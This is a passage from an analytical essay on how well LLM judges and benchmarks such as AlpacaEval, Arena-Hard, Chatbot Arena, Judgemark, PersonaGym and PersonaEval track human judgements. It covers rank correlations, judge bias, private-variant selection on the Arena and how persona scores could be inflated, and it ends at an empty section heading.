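$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 when the two orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are the benchmarks best known for their high correlations with human rankings. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added the length correction. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced Arena-Hard in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They had GPT-4 Turbo filter 200,000 Arena prompts for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500. The judge compares each answer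 with one from an older GPT-4, in both orders. The correlations below were calculated against several versions of the human ranking.

| Benchmark | Models | Human ranking | Spearman | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 38 | Arena | 0.94 | Dubois and colleagues |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 38 | Arena | 0.98 | Dubois and colleagues |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 20 | Arena, English | 0.919 | Li and colleagues |
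| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 20 | Arena, hard English prompts, style-controlled | 0.881 | Li and colleagues |
| MT-Bench | 20 | Arena, English | 0.899 | Li and colleagues |
| Arena-Hard | 20 | Arena, English | 0.932 | Li and colleagues |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 20 | Arena, hard English prompts, style-controlled | 0.986 | Li and colleagues |

The Arena-Hard abstract gives only the last figure, which requires hard prompts and an adjustment for style on both sides. Without these, the correlation is 0.932. AlpacaEval's rise from 0.94 to 0.98 is also less certain than it looks, since Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the difference.

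The correlation depends on the combination of judge, prompts and models. When Li and colleagues changed only Arena-Hard's judge, the correlation with the English ranking was 0.705 with Llama 3 70B as judge, 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also built benchmarks of 250 prompts from WildChat, a separate collection of real conversations. Randomly chosen prompts gave a correlation of 0.455, and prompts that passed their filter gave 0.915. The WildChat result suggests that Arena-Hard's high correlation isn't due only to reusing the Arena's own prompts.

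A benchmark's ranking can correlate above 0.9 with people's ranking even if it orders similar models at random. Suppose a benchmark correctly sorts 20 models into four tiers of five, but orders the models within each tier at random. Its Spearman correlation with the true order would average 0.94, slightly above Arena-Hard's 0.932. Li and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of models the two rankings put in opposite orders. Arena-Hard's tau of 0.80 means that 19 of the 190 pairs were reversed, and the hypothetical benchmark would reverse 20 on average. These correlations don't show that Arena-Hard orders close models at random, but they don't rule it out either. The 20 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to Vicuna-33B, so many pairs were easy to order, whereas a developer choosing between two leading models needs a benchmark that orders the hard pairs correctly.

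Li and colleagues therefore add a measure called separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. MT-Bench correlates with the Arena at 0.899 but separates only 22.6% of pairs, while Arena-Hard separates 87.4%. Separability is useful, but it measures precision rather than validity, so even a benchmark that scored answers by their length could separate models very well.

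### How a poor judge can produce a good ranking

A judge that agrees only moderately with people on individual pairs, with a kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench for example, can still rank models correctly because its mistakes can cancel out. Suppose model A deserves to win 60% of its comparisons with model B, and the judge picks the right winner 70% of the time, whichever model deserves the win. A keeps 70% of the wins it deserves and gains 30% of the wins B deserves. Its reported win rate is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$, so the judge still ranks A above B.

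More generally, let $w$ be the win rate that A deserves, $a$ the judge's accuracy when A deserves the win, and $b$ its accuracy when B does. The reported win rate is

$$\hat{w} = wa + (1-w)(1-b)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, this simplifies to $\hat{w} - 0.5 = (2a-1)(w-0.5)$. As long as the judge is right more than half the time, the better model still leads, but by a smaller margin. In the example, A's margin over 50% shrinks from 10 points to 4, so the benchmark needs about six times as many comparisons to detect it with the same confidence.

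Now suppose the judge is right 60% of the time when A deserves the win and 80% of the time when B does. A's reported win rate is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.44$, so B ranks above A. The judge's overall accuracy is 68%, only two points lower than before. Adding more comparisons would just make the wrong order look more certain.

Mistakes favor one model in this way when its answers have more of something the judge overvalues. If B writes longer answers and the judge overvalues length, B will win some comparisons it should lose. In the earlier decomposition, bias can change the models' order only if its average differs between them. So a high rank correlation suggests that the judge's bias was small, that it was similar across the models, or that the better models happened to benefit from it.

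The last possibility is dangerous because, as Dubois and colleagues note, a feature such as length can predict human preferences at first and then stop predicting them once developers optimise for the benchmark. AlpacaEval's original designers didn't control for length because people in their data had preferences about it similar to the judge's. The benchmark's correlation with the Arena was 0.94, even though asking a model for more detail could raise the model's win rate considerably.

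### One impression behind five criteria

A judge can also rank models well overall without measuring the separate qualities in its rubric. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem with Arena-Hard's questions. Their judge compares each pair of answers on five criteria defined in its prompt: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It gives a verdict on each criterion, on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It then considers how much each criterion should count for the task and gives an overall verdict on the same scale.

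If the overall verdict follows from the criteria, the five criterion scores should predict it. Feuer and colleagues tested this with a regression,

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict on comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight of that criterion. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. The better of the two models left these shares of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained:

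| Judge | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 51.9% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 70.8% | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that these judges don't follow their rubrics. But part of the unexplained variation may arise because the prompt tells the judge to weigh the criteria differently for different tasks, while the regression uses one set of weights for all of them. A judge that gave the most weight to correctness in a coding answer and to style in a poem would be following its instructions, but the regression would still leave some variation unexplained. The researchers' script also failed to extract between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts, depending on the setting, and recorded them as "no preference". Even so, these two problems are unlikely to account for unexplained variation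 near 90%.

Feuer and colleagues checked whether the criteria were distinct. In one setting, the rank correlation between criteria, averaged over the four judges, was above 0.93 for most pairs. One explanation is a halo effect, where the judge bases all five scores on a general impression. But the models in that setting ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and GPT-4 is presumably better on nearly every criterion, which could also explain the correlation. Testing models that are equally good overall but have different strengths would be more informative. Without such a test, publishing five separate scores from these judges would claim much more detail than the evidence supports.

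Most of this is not visible in the final ranking. Arena-Hard counts a strong preference three times as heavily as a weak one, fits a Bradley-Terry model, and gives each model a single score. At the level of these model scores, the criteria predicted the overall score almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.998. Feuer and colleagues say that the conversion to ratings hides real uncertainty.

Some of that improvement is legitimate, since averaging removes noise, though not bias. But a close fit was also easy to get, because each set had only 10 to 12 models and the regression had five weights to adjust. The ratings also assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. Arena-Hard can't reveal violations of this assumption because it compares each model only with the baseline. Its narrow confidence intervals mean that similar questions would probably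 give a similar ranking, but they don't show whether the judge applied the rubric.

Feuer and colleagues got these results using their own five-criterion prompt and four fairly weak judges. They didn't test GPT-4 Turbo, Arena-Hard's default judge. The findings therefore give more reason to be wary of reading separate criteria into a judged score than to doubt Arena-Hard's published ranking.

### What the votes measure

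Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard". They treat it as the best large public source of human judgements, but acknowledge that internet users may focus more on surface features than on things that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer has much the same trouble checking the reply as an LLM judge that can't solve the problem it is grading.

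Style is the best-known complication. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the Arena, published a second ranking that controls for answer length and the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. A benchmark developer therefore has at least two human rankings to choose from, and neither is obviously the right one. Voters may overrate answers that merely look thorough, but headings and lists can also make an answer easier to use, in which case controlling for them discards a real difference in quality.

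Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so has a commercial interest in the question, criticizes the Arena much more harshly. Its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer that invented something Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. If every vote had picked one of two answers, a coin toss would have produced about 50% disagreement. Taken at face value, the 52% would mean that the votes contain no information about quality as Surge defines it. That seems too strong for the Arena as a whole, because its ranking puts much more capable models above weaker ones. A sample with many close or difficult pairs could produce such a figure even if the whole leaderboard still had some value.

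### Private testing and the Arena dispute

Developers can also select for high scores on the Arena, which makes it a less independent standard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies were testing several unreleased models there under anonymous labels and could choose which one to publish. By their count, Meta tested 27 such models and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as they disclose.

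Choosing the best of several scores adds an upward bias even when the models are equally good. If $\hat{\beta}_k$ is the estimated rating of variant $k$, the published rating is

$$\hat{\beta}_{\text{best}} = \max\{\hat{\beta}_1, \ldots, \hat{\beta}_N\}$$

and its expected value is higher than that of a single submission, because the variant that wins has usually been lucky as well as good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models fell between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

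LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could test multiple variants, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also noted that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a provider that publishes only its best score is selecting for that noise.

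Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poor guide to how much this selection raises a score, because their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of variance. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The scores of the Aya-Vision-8B copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Gains of 11 or 20 points are far below 100, but large enough to change the order of closely matched models.

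LMArena also pointed out that new votes dilute the effect. If 1,000 votes determined which variant to publish and 2,000 new ones followed, a 20-point gain from luck would fall to about 7. It argued that any lasting gain must come from a better model. The Decoder reported a similar statement from the operators, who said it was good if testing helped models fit the preferences of millions of people.

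This defence works only to the extent that voters reward quality. New votes correct for luck, but if a variant did well because voters like emojis, new voters will probably like them too. For example, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 tuned to appeal to voters, and it ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public release. When the public version came out, they noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies that had done well on the leaderboard.

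Training on Arena conversations raises a similar problem. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data and raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and 500 fixed prompts, and is "not representative of Chatbot Arena". But two of Arena-Hard's developers, Li and Chiang, had also worked on the Arena's style controls, and their paper reported a correlation of up to 0.986 between the two rankings. Both claims could be true, because the correlation was measured on 20 models that existed in April 2024 and might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena-style data.

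Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each provider to a fixed number of private variants, perhaps three at once. Arena has since changed some of its rules, but not the central one. Its policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets providers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before testing finishes. Arena now marks the score of any model that it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A provider that wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, which addresses another of the complaints. The April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed providers to choose a system prompt for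 a public model, but the newer policy omits that sentence.

Arena now also publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, derived from the confidence intervals. Anyone validating a benchmark could use these ranges to avoid penalising it for ordering two models differently from Arena when the votes don't show which is better.

Another recent change makes it more important to choose the standard carefully. Arena launched AutoEvals on July 30, 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. AutoEvals ranks models using reward models, which are trained to predict which answer people will prefer, in this case based on the votes of Arena's users. Correlating an LLM-judged benchmark with that ranking would compare one automated judge with another, and any bias that both had learned from the same voters would raise the correlation.

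### Creative writing as a test case

Creative writing is hard to validate this way, because a model with a high overall Arena rating may not write good fiction. EQ-Bench, a group of public leaderboards that covers emotional intelligence and creative writing, also has a benchmark for judges, called *Judgemark*. A judge scores 19 pieces of writing from each of 19 models, rating each piece on 36 narrow criteria for good and bad writing. The prompt includes the original writing task, an example response and detailed scoring instructions. According to EQ-Bench, scoring pieces this way is harder than choosing the better of two.

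The final Judgemark score is the average of four quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{Judgemark} = \frac{\bar{r} + \bar{\tau} + F + s}{4}$$

The first two, $\bar{r}$ and $\bar{\tau}$, are average Pearson and Kendall correlations with outside rankings, which EQ-Bench lists as its own emotional intelligence scores and the Arena's ratings. $F$ measures how clearly the judge tells the 19 models apart, and $s$ is the spread of the scores it gives them.

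None of the four directly measures whether readers think the writing is good. A judge can do well on the correlations by giving high marks to models that are strong in general, which would be reasonable if general ability and writing ability always went together. The other half of the score depends on how well the judge separates the models, whatever the basis, so a judge that gave very high marks to ornate prose and very low marks to plain prose could do well on it. The correlations are also imprecise. With only 19 models, an observed correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.96, so small differences between judges mean little. EQ-Bench warns that results vary between runs and that its estimates of self-preference come from small samples.

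In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) instead compared judges with readers' preferences about particular stories. They collected pairs of stories from Reddit, 43,827 for training and 2,480 for testing. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, agreed with the human preference on 73% of test pairs. They also trained two kinds of reward model on the training pairs, and both reached 78%. With 2,480 test pairs, a five-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

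The gap is harder to interpret, because a Reddit vote records that someone liked a story enough to click an arrow. The total also depends on how many people saw the story, which varies with when the author posted it and how high it appeared on the page, so a fair comparison has to correct for exposure. Even with a perfect correction, the votes would reflect the tastes of people who read amateur fiction on Reddit, who might favor a clever twist or a funny last line more than an editor would. Since the reward models learned from the same site that supplied the test pairs, their five-point gain could come from learning what makes writing good, what Reddit readers like, or both.

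Fein and colleagues' online study provides better evidence. They asked people about newly generated stories and report that the trained models' rankings matched people's preferences more closely. This extends the result beyond old Reddit posts to the kind of text a writing benchmark has to judge.

An accuracy of 73% still doesn't guarantee the right ranking. In the earlier example, model A deserves to win 60% of its comparisons with model B. If the judge is right 69% of the time when A deserves the win and 79% of the time when B does, its overall accuracy is 73%, but A's reported win rate is 49.8%, so the ten-point difference in accuracy erases A's lead. For a benchmark of fiction, it would help to report accuracy separately for each pair of models, because a judge that favors one model's prose could have high average accuracy and still rank the wrong model first.

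## Can LLM judges tell whether a persona is played well?

A role-play reply can be well written and still be wrong for the character. Persona fidelity covers at least three abilities. Suppose a model plays an old sea captain who once lost a ship in a storm. It needs to recall the facts of his life, such as the ship's name, and talk like a sea captain. It also needs to behave as he would in situations his description doesn't mention, for instance by refusing a profitable voyage because a storm looks possible.

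A model can have any one of these abilities without the others. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* that a reply can get the character's facts right and still be out of character. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a paper on personalising AI systems, notes that a model can keep up a persona's voice without predicting what that person would decide. A judge can check facts against the description and see the manner of speech in the text, but to assess behaviour it has to work out what the character would do.

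### PersonaGym and a puzzling tie

Samuel, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *PersonaGym*, built a benchmark from 200 personas, such as a 36-year-old environmental lawyer from Australia. For each persona, GPT-4o picks suitable settings from a list of 150 and writes ten questions for each of five tasks, making 10,000 questions in total:

- Expected Action asks what the persona would do in a given situation.
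- Action Justification asks why the persona did something.
- Linguistic Habits tests vocabulary, tone and style of speech.
- Persona Consistency asks directly about the persona's attributes.
- Toxicity Control poses a provocative question and rewards a reply that isn't toxic.

GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B each grade the replies from 1 to 5. Their rubric describes what each grade requires and includes a sample answer for each grade. An LLM writes these samples for the specific persona and question. PersonaScore is the average over both judges and all five tasks.

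*Beyond Recall* classifies PersonaGym as a test of surface consistency. That is a little harsh, since two of PersonaGym's tasks are about actions. But a short persona description rarely determines what the person would do, and PersonaGym has no record of a real person's choices to compare with. The judge can only decide whether the action seems plausible for such a person, and stereotyped actions usually seem plausible.

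In the version that Samuel and colleagues published in November 2025, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller, older Llama 3 8B had the same PersonaScore:

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Action Justification | 4.51 | 4.55 |
| Expected Action | 4.20 | 4.43 |
| Linguistic Habits | 4.10 | 3.97 |
| Persona Consistency | 4.67 | 4.77 |
| Toxicity Control | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| PersonaScore | 4.49 | 4.49 |

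Samuel and colleagues conclude that a larger or more capable model isn't necessarily better at playing a persona. That may be true, but the tie between GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 8B is weak evidence for it. The two models scored differently on individual tasks, and GPT-4.1 tied only because of Toxicity Control, which measures restraint rather than acting. Claude 3 Haiku scored 4.94 on that task even though it refused role-play questions far more often than any other model. Without Toxicity Control, Llama 3 8B would lead GPT-4.1 by 4.43 to 4.37.

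The judges may also have trouble telling competent replies apart. Eight of the ten models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5, scored between 4.36 and 4.51. Samuel and colleagues checked for judge bias by having four models grade the same replies, and found no significant differences. But all those replies came from GPT-4.1, so the check couldn't show whether a judge favours one model's replies over another's.

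The human study covers only GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B, not the two tied models. Five annotators used the judges' rubric to grade 1,500 replies from these three models. The Spearman correlation between PersonaScore and the human scores averaged 0.75 across the models, but on Persona Consistency it was 0.85 for Llama 2 13B, 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.40 for Llama 2 70B. Samuel and colleagues suspect that larger models give more ambiguous replies. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B averaged about 4.7 on this task, which leaves little variation to correlate. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 8B score just as high, so the judges' scores for them may be similarly uninformative.

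In one case that Samuel and colleagues describe, three models played a 22-year-old writer from London discussing a work of art. The judges gave the replies 4.5, 4.5 and 4.0, while people gave them 2.0, 2.0 and 3.0, so the reply that people rated highest got the judges' lowest score. The people found the language too plain for a writer.

PersonaGym grades single replies, so it can't detect a persona that fades over a conversation. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. A judge's scores for knowledge, style and staying in character all fell as the conversations went on. The scores fell further when users asked for ordinary help, such as a travel plan, than when users interviewed the character. The models' measured personality traits also drifted towards those they showed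 with no persona.

PersonaScores from different judges aren't directly comparable either. *PsyAgent* (2026) reran PersonaGym with Llama 3.3 70B as the only grader and says the result is not an exact reproduction of the original.

### Recognising who is speaking

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PersonaEval* that a judge can't assess how well a character is played if it can't recognise that character. In their benchmark, the judge reads two turns of dialogue, is told who speaks the first, and has to identify who speaks the second. It reads profiles of the candidates, usually four, and divides its confidence among them. Most items come from 771 English novels, and others come from Chinese screenplays and from videos in which experts explain a subject at five levels, from child to expert. For the novels and screenplays, the wrong candidates have profiles similar to the right candidate's.

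The best model, a March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, while twenty people averaged 90.8%. One item from a Harry Potter novel shows the kind of clue that models miss. The unknown speaker recalls something that "Mr. Weasley" said. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave Ron Weasley 85% of its confidence, reasoning that he would naturally quote his father. The speaker is Harry, since Ron would call his father "Dad".

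The 68.8% is Gemini's accuracy on items selected for being hard for another model, Qwen-max, so it doesn't estimate how often Gemini recognises characters in ordinary dialogue. Zhou and colleagues started with more than 110,000 items, removed very short replies, and then kept only the 28,565 items where Qwen-max gave the right answer no more than 50% confidence. If Gemini had got every discarded item right, its accuracy on the original pool would have been about 92%. The true figure is probably lower, but the filter clearly makes a large difference. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may bias the benchmark towards items that are hard for Qwen models in particular.

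The human figure comes from a different sample, so the gap of 22 points isn't a direct comparison. People answered 50 items that DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues call this choice conservative and expect people to do better on the full benchmark. That doesn't follow, because items that DeepSeek-R1 gets wrong may be easy for people. When a model is confidently wrong, it has often missed a clear clue in the text, such as "Mr. Weasley". A line that almost anyone could have spoken is more likely to leave a model unsure, and so to be left out of the human sample.

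The sample also contained only three items from the Chinese screenplays. Participants, who could use translation tools, got 60% of these right on average, almost the same as Gemini's 60.3% on all the screenplay items. Three items are far too few to show that people and Gemini do equally well on the screenplays, and the evidence that people do better overall comes almost entirely from English novels.

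Some of the published examples are flawed. One lists "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as separate candidates. Another, from *A Storm of Swords*, marks Tywin Lannister as the correct speaker, although according to the accompanying analysis the speaker must be Tyrion. If the benchmark contains many such items, judges lose points for good answers.

Two turns also give the judge less context than a real role-play conversation would, though the character profiles partly make up for this. Zhou and colleagues present the short format as a first step towards longer dialogues.

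The most basic objection to PersonaEval is that a role-play judge already knows which character it is assessing. The skills still overlap, since a judge that attributes "Mr. Weasley" to Ron probably wouldn't penalise a model for saying it while playing Ron. But a catchphrase can make a character easy to recognise even when the performance is poor. PersonaEval is therefore better evidence that judges in 2025 missed clues about relationships than that they would rank performances wrongly.

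Newer judges are likely to do better at this. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, got 54.0% right, while Qwen2.5-32B, which is the same size but lacks that training, got 37.7%. But two ByteDance models trained on role-play data did worse than the models they were based on.

### Opposites and near misses

Li and colleagues tested two judges from the 2026 generation, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on a task much closer to actual judging. The judge reads a personality profile, some dialogue and a reply, then rates from 1 to 5 how well the reply fits the profile. Most profiles describe someone who is high or low on one of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

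For the easy test, Li and colleagues kept each reply and reversed its profile, for example from high openness to low openness. For the hard test, they built near misses in two ways. In one scenario, Eesha's friend Kevion congratulates her on finishing her book, and the reply for a highly agreeable Eesha thanks him warmly for his kindness. For one near miss, they kept the profile but used the reply for a highly extraverted Eesha, who thanks Kevion and says she is taking him out for dinner and drinks. For the other, they kept the agreeable reply but changed the profile to high neuroticism.

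Strict group accuracy is the share of groups in which the matching reply and profile score higher than every mismatch, so a tie counts as a failure. Pair-AUC looks at each match and mismatch separately, and gives half credit for a tie. This table shows both measures, in per cent:

| Judge | Opposites, strict | Opposites, Pair-AUC | Near misses, strict | Near misses, Pair-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
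| GPT-5.4, one overall grade | 97.0 | 98.5 | 44.6 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one overall grade | 94.9 | 97.4 | 40.9 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5, one overall grade | 77.8 | 85.9 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5, separate dimensions | 97.6 | 97.6 | 68.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1, one overall grade | 55.2 | 70.9 | 3.9 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1, separate dimensions | 93.3 | 93.3 | 60.3 | 75.9 |
| People | 98.0 | 99.6 | 75.0 | 90.5 |

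GPT-5.4's fall in strict accuracy from 97.0% to 44.6% exaggerates how often near misses fooled the judge. A near-miss group has two mismatches instead of one, so guessing would succeed less often. Ties also lower strict accuracy, because a group with a tie counts as failed, whereas Pair-AUC gives half a point for a tie and one point for a win. With two comparisons per group, a Pair-AUC of 78.9% means an average of 1.578 points out of 2. The groups that GPT-5.4 got right contribute $2 \times 0.446 = 0.892$ of this, which leaves 0.686 for the other 55.4% of groups, or 1.24 points each. A failed group with no ties can earn at most 1 point, while a win and a tie earn 1.5, so at least 26% of all groups must have consisted of one win and one tie. Breaking only those ties at random would raise strict accuracy to about 58%.

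This is still much worse than 97.0%. But the two measures can't show how often GPT-5.4 gave a near miss the higher grade, because its failures could all have been ties. On opposites, all of its failures were ties.

People also found near misses harder. Three annotators gave near misses an average of 2.24 and the matching replies 4.21, so they usually saw a mismatch. Some labels may still be unfair. A profile of high agreeableness doesn't specify how extraverted Eesha is, so an invitation to dinner isn't clearly out of character. The annotators rated only 50 groups from this test, so their 75.0% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

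### Scoring the dimensions separately

Li and colleagues' remedy is a method called PRISM, which has no connection with the dataset of chatbot ratings of the same name. It replaces the overall grade with judgments on three dimensions. Task framing is what the reply tries to do, interpersonal stance is how the speaker relates to the other person, and linguistic style is how the speaker puts things. For each dimension, the judge chooses among three labels that describe a reply as fitting the persona, as unclear or generic, or as contrary to it. PRISM doesn't use the choice itself. It reads off the probability $q_d(A)$ that the model assigns to the fitting label on dimension $d$, and averages the three:

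$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3} q_d(A)$$

A reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would score 0.6, and the low third value would point to the style as the problem.

On near misses, PRISM raised strict accuracy from 36.5% to 68.2% with Qwen2.5 and from 3.9% to 60.3% with Llama 3.1. Much of this gain comes from the finer scale, because averages of probabilities almost never tie, whereas whole grades from 1 to 5 often do. Pair-AUC is a fairer comparison, and it still rose substantially, by 9 points for Qwen2.5 and 18 for Llama 3.1. This puts Qwen2.5 slightly above GPT-5.4 by Pair-AUC, though strict accuracy would put it far ahead.

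It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from separating the dimensions. With Qwen2.5, scoring any single dimension gave a strict accuracy of 61% or 62% on near misses, and combining all three added only about six points. Asking GPT-5.4 to consider the three dimensions before giving an ordinary grade raised its accuracy by two points, but the same instruction lowered Qwen2.5's from 36.5% to 28.4%. A control that applied PRISM's label-probability scoring to one overall question would separate the effect of the dimensions from that of the finer scale.

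PRISM also needs access to the model's probabilities, so Li and colleagues ran it only on open models.

### What the validation studies compare

Papers on role-play often include a small study in which people check the judge. *Persistent Personas?*, *RoleFUZZER* (2026) and *LegalWorld* (2026) report useful figures from such studies, as does PersonaGym. *RoleFUZZER* looks for user behaviour that makes models break their assigned roles, and *LegalWorld* has models play the people in a legal case.

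| Study | Compared with people on | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel and colleagues | 1,500 replies | Spearman 0.40 to 0.85, by task and model |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | 50 items for each of five measures | Cohen's kappa of 0.12, 0.44 and 0.96 on three of them |
| *RoleFUZZER* | Conversations in five roles | 76.1% overall, 90.7% on clear breaches |
| *LegalWorld* | 582 pairs of scores | Within one point: 92.8% for lawyers, 56.7% for clients |

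The range of kappas, from 0.12 to 0.96, reflects the tasks more than persona fidelity. The judge, a small model called Selene Mini, reached 0.96 when deciding whether a reply explicitly refused a request, which is easy to see. It reached only 0.12 when choosing the better of two answers to general instructions, which Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute to pairs in which both answers were equally acceptable. The kappa of 0.44 is for questions about the character, so it bears more directly on role-play. For the fidelity scores that fell over long conversations, they report that the judge matched the human score exactly 64% of the time and was within one point 94% of the time. One of the paper's authors supplied all 250 human ratings, so the study can't show how closely people agree with one another.

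*RoleFUZZER* reports that its annotators agreed with each other 77.0% of the time overall and 91.0% on clear breaches, and that GPT-5-mini's judgments matched theirs almost exactly as often. This is encouraging, but the percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement, which can be high if clear breaches are rare.

In *LegalWorld*, how often the LLM judge agrees with people depends heavily on the role. People accepted clients who spoke knowledgeably about the law, but the judge held clients too strictly to a stereotype and treated such speech as stepping outside the role. Pooling all the roles in a benchmark would hide this difference, and a model could raise its score by playing clients as more ignorant of the law than real clients are.

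A high correlation in such a study may not carry over to near misses. Suppose a judge's score equals the true quality of a reply plus an independent error. If quality has standard deviation $\sigma_q$ and the error has standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the correlation between score and quality is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

With $\sigma_q = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 0.6$, which could describe a sample that mixes replies in character with replies that ignore the persona, the correlation is 0.86. If every reply is at least competent, so that $\sigma_q$ is only 0.3, the same judge with errors of the same size has a correlation of 0.45.

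Near misses may be worse than this, because the judge's errors probably depend on the reply. The judge gives a warm, fluent reply credit for features that many personas share. Li and colleagues also tested Selene Mini, and its Pair-AUC was 82.8% on opposites and 66.0% on near misses (chance is 50%). It could probably detect a model that had dropped its persona, which is what Luz de Araujo and colleagues mostly needed, but it would be a poor choice for ranking two models that both play their personas well.

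### How caricature could raise a persona score

The rubrics suggest that a model can raise its persona score in several ways without playing the character better. One is to restate the character's biography. The knowledge rubric in *Persistent Personas?* gives a 5 to a reply that is fully consistent with the character's background. Repeating the description is a safe way to stay consistent, even though it would be unnatural in the fortieth round of a conversation.

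Catchphrases are just as easy to add. Some persona descriptions that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used include one, such as "No one fights like Gaston" for the hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*. A model can copy the catchphrase into almost any reply, and the style rubric doesn't explicitly penalize overuse.

A model can also exaggerate the character's traits, and PRISM may be especially vulnerable to this. For the stance of a highly agreeable persona, its three labels are roughly warm and accommodating, weakly marked or generic, and blunt. An agreeable person asked for the time might just give it, which is a generic reply. A gushing reply is less natural but more likely to get the warm label. Since the score depends only on the probability of the fitting label, a persona that shows its main trait in every sentence should score well.

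These are predictions from the rubrics, not measured effects. Researchers could easily test them by adding a catchphrase, a line of biography or a stronger expression of the trait to finished replies, then having both a judge and people rate the two versions. If an edit raised the judge's scores but not people's, it would count as gaming. Some of these edits may fool people too. PersonaGym's annotators marked down the London writer's replies, and Samuel and colleagues note that only one of the three used British vernacular, though plenty of young London writers would describe a painting without slang.

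Luz de Araujo and colleagues' personality measure leaves less room for exaggeration. A judge estimates the character's Big Five traits from interview answers, and the measure is the distance between those estimates and reference values for the character. Exaggerating a trait therefore worsens the score as much as understating it by the same amount, unless the reference value is already at the end of the scale.

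*Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) instead uses GPT-4o to score each sentence separately and discard those that reveal too little about personality. This can catch a single lapse that an overall grade would miss. But a benchmark that averaged only the remaining sentences could give full marks to an otherwise generic reply with one emphatically in-character line.

### Training on persona scores

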